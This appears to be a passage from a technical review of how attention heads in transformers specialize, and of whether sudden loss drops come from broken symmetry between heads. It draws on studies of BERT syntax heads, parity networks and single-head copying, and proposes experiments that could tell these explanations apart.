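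The cascade from strong to weak features suggests that the four relations would share a threshold only if they were about equally strong. A simpler explanation for a shared threshold is that a head learned to attend to a nearby position, which would raise several scores at once because three of the four relations often link words that are close together. In the full-size BERT, guessing the word at a fixed distance did almost as well as the best head on one of these three relations. Plotting the fixed-distance score next to each relation's curve would show how much of the rise requires grammar.

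#### Does the learning rate matter?

If the threshold depends only on the information in the data, changing how the model is trained shouldn't move it. Catteau and colleagues repeated the experiment with learning rates from half to four times the original, using two seeds each. The score rose and levelled off at every rate, so the effect isn't limited to one learning rate. But they acknowledge that, with early stopping, the critical number of sequences depends on the learning rate. The threshold therefore depends at least partly on how the model is trained.

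They name two further limits. A phase transition in the strict sense exists only in infinitely large systems, so no experiment on a finite model can prove one. The models were also trained with early stopping, while the theory describes convergence to the minimum of a penalized loss. They propose training to convergence with different procedures to see whether the threshold stays the same, and repeating the comparison across model sizes. A steeper rise in wider models would be good evidence for a transition, because finite size blurs a true threshold.

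Catteau and colleagues trained to convergence on Yüksel and colleagues' artificial task. As the data set grew, the model's predictions resembled those of reference models that used one, then two, then three groups of positions. Yüksel and colleagues had already seen fewer stages with less data. With 600 sequences, their model gave the third group hardly any attention even when it overfitted. The cascade thus extends to a task with softmax attention, trained value matrices and tokens that depend on one another, though both teams compared predictions rather than overlaps between heads.

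### How close is the match?

The BERT experiment supports one part of the theory, that syntactic attention needs a certain amount of data and appears quickly once the model has it. It doesn't test whether interchangeable heads took on different roles.

The overall attachment score in this experiment is even less informative about the heads' roles than the one in the original BERT study, which could use a different head for each relation. Catteau and colleagues chose a single head for all relations, so their main curve would look the same whether the other 31 heads copied that head, took different roles or did nothing. The scores for separate relations can come from different heads, but these scores don't show whether the heads actually differ.

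A threshold in the amount of data doesn't require a division of roles either. Catteau and colleagues cite a calculation by Lavie and colleagues (2026) in which a single copying head appears at such a threshold.

The BERT measurements lack a counterpart of q. In the solvable model, the best head's overlap with the flipping feature is zero in both of the first two phases, so only the distance between heads distinguishes these phases. The same would be true of BERT. In training that repeats the same 1,000 sequences thousands of times, its heads could easily fit chance patterns in the text and become different without specializing. The attachment score would then stay low, as it would if the heads were identical.

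The solvable model predicts that heads in the same layer have similar role scores below the threshold and different ones above it. The 105 models from the main experiment would be enough to test this, using the same two measurements required for BERT's training checkpoints, which are the role scores of every head and the similarity of every pair of heads.

Low similarity below the threshold would be hard to interpret, because BERT's heads start out different and early stopping may leave them close to their random initial weights, whereas the solvable model describes networks that no longer depend on their initial weights. High similarity would be much more informative. If heads in a layer were clearly more alike just below the threshold than in the untrained model, and took on different relations just above it, BERT would match the theory in how its heads behave as well as in the shape of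 its curves.

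## Can the loss drop suddenly without any division of roles?

The loss can drop suddenly even in networks with only one attention head or one hidden unit, where no division of roles is possible. A plateau followed by a sudden drop is therefore evidence of specialization only if other causes have been excluded. One such cause, seen in the induction experiments, is that parts of a circuit in different layers have to fit together before any of them helps. Units can also specialize without a visible plateau, because uneven data can hide it.

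### One hidden unit

Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, trained networks on parity. In one version, the input is a string of 50 random signs, each +1 or −1, and the label is the product of the signs at three fixed positions. The network has to find those positions among 19,600 possible sets of three. Finding only two doesn't improve its predictions, because the third sign is still random. The error therefore stays near chance for most of training and then falls quickly.

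The sudden drop happened in almost every kind of network Barak and colleagues tried, including some with a single hidden unit. These units had an activation function that rises and falls repeatedly, such as a sine wave, which lets one unit compute a parity by itself. There was no second unit to swap it with, so the drop can't have come from a broken permutation symmetry. Barak and colleagues also show that training gradually strengthens the weights on the right positions long before the error noticeably falls, so it doesn't find them by luck.

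### One attention head

Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, found the same pattern in a one-layer, one-head transformer. In their main task, the model receives 16 numbers from 1 to 16 and must copy the first, then output the sum of each neighbouring pair modulo 17. The model uses linear attention, which leaves out the softmax, because softmax can slow learning. Every training step uses 256 new sequences, so the model can't memorize examples.

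During the plateau, the model gets the first output right, since it only has to copy a number, but gets most of the others wrong. Within about 50 steps, it also repeats itself, with roughly 80 percent of its outputs matching the next one, compared with about 6 percent in correct answers. At the same time, its vectors for different output positions become nearly parallel, with an average cosine of about 0.95. Gopalani and Hu call this representation collapse.

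The attention pattern starts to improve before the loss does. The share of attention (ignoring its sign) that goes to the numbers needed for each sum rose from near 0 to near 0.8 over training. It was already rising between steps 50 and 150, when the loss hardly moved. The repetition and the cosine also began to fall during this period.

Gopalani and Hu changed attention during training to find out whether it controls the length of the plateau. They also retrained the model with some of its parts fixed at their values from an earlier run.

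| Change to training | Loss plateau | Peak cosine between positions |
|---|---|---|
| None | Long | About 0.95 |
| Attention to the right numbers multiplied by 10 | Shorter | About 0.6 |
| Attention to the right numbers multiplied by 0.2 or 0.5 | Longer | High for longer |
| Trained queries, keys and embeddings supplied | No clear plateau | About 0.45 |
| Trained values and outputs supplied as well | No clear plateau | About 0.15 |
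| Trained feedforward layer or embeddings supplied | Still long | Still high |

The model has only one head, but the many interchangeable hidden units in its feedforward layer could have caused the drop by breaking a symmetry among themselves. The last three rows are also evidence against this explanation. If it were right, supplying a trained feedforward layer should have removed the plateau and training the layer from scratch should have kept it, but the opposite happened. One kind of symmetry does remain, because swapping the coordinates of the head's query and key vectors doesn't change what the head does.

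The plateau and the collapse also occurred with more heads, with two to six layers, with softmax and with plain gradient descent. Softmax made the plateau longer. The task mattered more than these changes. When the correct answer was the first number repeated 16 times, the loss had no noticeable plateau.

#### Parallel tokens are not parallel heads

Gopalani and Hu measured representation collapse by comparing positions in a text, whereas the theory compares units. The two measurements can therefore disagree, even though collapse resembles the theory's first sign, in which similarity rises on the plateau and falls as the loss drops. Suppose a model with two units reads two texts, and the units' activities are 1 and 0 at every position in the first text and 0 and 1 at every position in the second. The positions within each text are parallel, but the units are not redundant because they respond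 to different texts. Conversely, heads can be nearly identical while the tokens they process remain distinct.

The same caution applies to larger models. Gopalani and Hu had early checkpoints of four Pythia models, with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, generate eight tokens for each of 100 school science questions. The average cosine similarity between the vectors for these tokens was 0.4 to 0.65 before training and rose above 0.9 within a few steps. In OLMo-2 7B, it fell from about 0.93 at step 150, the earliest trained checkpoint, to about 0.43 at step 600.

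Many of the early Pythia outputs repeated one token, such as a line break, and such similar inputs could make the vectors alike. The cosines were similar when the models sampled tokens from their predictions, so repetition is probably not the whole explanation. A model that has learned only which tokens are common would make much the same prediction everywhere, which would make its vectors nearly parallel. These measurements don't show whether any heads were alike, or whether the end of the collapse coincided with a drop in the loss.

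### A jump in the amount of data

A single head can also change abruptly as the data set grows. In *Phase Transitions in Attention*, Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026) studied a head that learns to copy the previous token, which is the first half of an induction circuit. Their one-layer, one-head model reads sequences of 25 tokens from a vocabulary of five. It uses a single matrix in place of separate query and key matrices, which removes the symmetry that remains in Gopalani and Hu's model.

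Two order parameters describe the attention pattern calculated to be most probable after training on P sequences with a penalty on large weights. One measures how far the head spreads its attention evenly over the sequence, and the other measures how far it concentrates on the previous token. There is no overlap between heads to calculate.

With softmax, attention stays even until P reaches about 300. The best solution then switches to copying, and the loss falls discontinuously. With linear attention, the head ignores the sequence at first. In the theory, it begins to attend to all tokens equally at a P of about 23, and this change is continuous. It then gradually concentrates on the previous token at several hundred sequences. Networks trained with Adam, a standard optimizer, matched both predictions. Lavie and colleagues left out linear-attention runs that settled on a worse solution,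 whereas every softmax run reached the best one.

A simplified version of the calculation shows where the jump comes from. Let s be the lead of the previous token's score over the others, and let a be the attention it receives. The penalty on the weights grows as s². The benefit at first grows as a², because the output weights have to develop along with the attention. The head then settles where

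B·a² − s²

is largest, with B increasing with the amount of data. Linear attention makes a proportional to s, so both terms grow at the same rate and neither favours a sudden leap. Softmax makes a = eˢ/(eˢ + 24) for 25 tokens. A small lead then brings almost no benefit, but a lead of 4 or 5 brings most of the attention. When B passes about 32.5, the best value of a jumps from 4 percent to 78 percent. Half-learned attention is never the best choice, because it costs a lot and gains little.

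The transition in linear attention breaks a sign symmetry, not a symmetry between heads. Reversing the sign of all the attention weights and of the output matrix leaves the network's function unchanged, and training has to settle on one sign. So even a proven case of symmetry breaking need not involve a division of roles.

Lavie and colleagues vary the amount of data and compare the finished models, while Gopalani and Hu follow a single run. This is why linear attention can be gradual in one study and abrupt in the other. Lavie and colleagues' conclusion that copying appears without warning with softmax attention therefore applies only to a series of finished models trained on more and more data. Within one run, the weights move in small steps, so the attention has to pass through intermediate values that one can measure.

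Catteau and colleagues cite this single-head threshold, and a similar change in one head could explain the jump in their BERT models.

### Tests that separate the explanations

The shape of the loss curve and the existence of a threshold don't identify the cause of the drop, so the evidence has to come from changing the heads or comparing them. Four tests are possible.

| Test | If a division of roles causes the drop | If something else causes it |
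|---|---|---|
| Train with one head | The drop disappears | The drop remains |
| Compare heads before and after | Alike before, different after | No particular pattern |
| Shrink only the initial differences between heads | The plateau gets longer | Little changes |
| Change the width | Depends on the set-up | Depends on the set-up |

#### Using one head

The clearest and most common test is to remove the division of roles and see whether the sudden drop remains. It remained in Gopalani and Hu's model, in the induction circuit with one head per layer, and with Barak and colleagues' single units. For these tasks, a division of roles isn't necessary for a sudden drop. Roles could still divide in a larger version of the same network, where the division might act together with whatever else causes the drop.

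The test works only if one head can do the whole task. If it can't, the drop may disappear simply because the model cannot solve the task. In the sparse-pattern task of Yüksel and colleagues, identical heads can do no more than one head, and they learned only the first of the three groups. So only the later improvements need a division of roles.

Nobody appears to have trained BERT with a single wide head in each layer to see whether the attachment score still jumps as the loss falls. If it did, interchangeable heads within a layer could not explain the jump.

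#### Comparing the heads

Yüksel and colleagues' three heads pass this test because they had converged on one group of positions by step 60, before they separated. The two list-sorting heads also pass. Verma's heads converged too, but they separated only after accuracy had levelled off. All of these heads come from small models trained on artificial tasks. This comparison is still missing for BERT and for induction heads in language models.

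#### Changing the initial differences

Making the initial differences between units ten times smaller should lengthen the plateau by 2.3τ, according to the escape formula. If the delay instead comes from assembling parts within one head, the differences between heads shouldn't affect the plateau's length much.

Yüksel and colleagues came close to this test when they reduced the range of the initial attention weights, which slowed learning. But smaller weights make the heads more similar and also make each head weaker. In the calculation with three parts of an induction circuit, weaker parts lengthened the plateau even though there were no heads to separate. Only the extreme case from Yüksel and colleagues, with identical heads, clearly shows that differences between heads are needed.

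A cleaner version would keep the average of the heads' initial weights fixed and vary only how far each head starts from that average. For example, two heads could start at w + δ and w − δ, with only δ varied. This would take little compute in the small induction models, where the cause of the drop is already fairly well understood, so it could be tried there before BERT.

#### Changing the width

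Width is the least informative of the four because it changes several things at once. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep Linear Networks* (2021) describes networks without activation functions, where the effect of width depends on how the initial weights scale with it. If the weights shrink quickly as the network gets wider, the plateaus get longer. If they shrink at a slower, critical rate, the plateaus stay about the same length.

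Adding hidden units can remove the plateau on the parity task. Barak and colleagues tested hidden units that raise their input to a power. With 100 or 1,000 of these units, the error fell steadily from the start, while most of their other networks stalled first.

A wider network may have more chances to detect the target. *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* (Singh, De Llanza and Buckley, 2026) calculates the trade-off between width and number of examples for parity in an idealized model of training. When the target is the product of k out of D signs and the initial weights are non-negative, the number of new examples needed to detect the target, multiplied by the effective width, is about D^(k−1), ignoring logarithmic factors. Effective width counts the different directions that the units' activities cover, so duplicate units don't increase it. Doubling the effective width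 halves the number of examples needed, whether or not the units later divide up any roles.

A shorter plateau in a model with more heads is therefore poor evidence for either explanation. A better test would be to add heads in separate runs, as exact copies of existing heads in one and with new random weights in the other, while keeping the model's initial output the same. If only the random heads made the loss drop earlier, the benefit would come from their diversity rather than their number.
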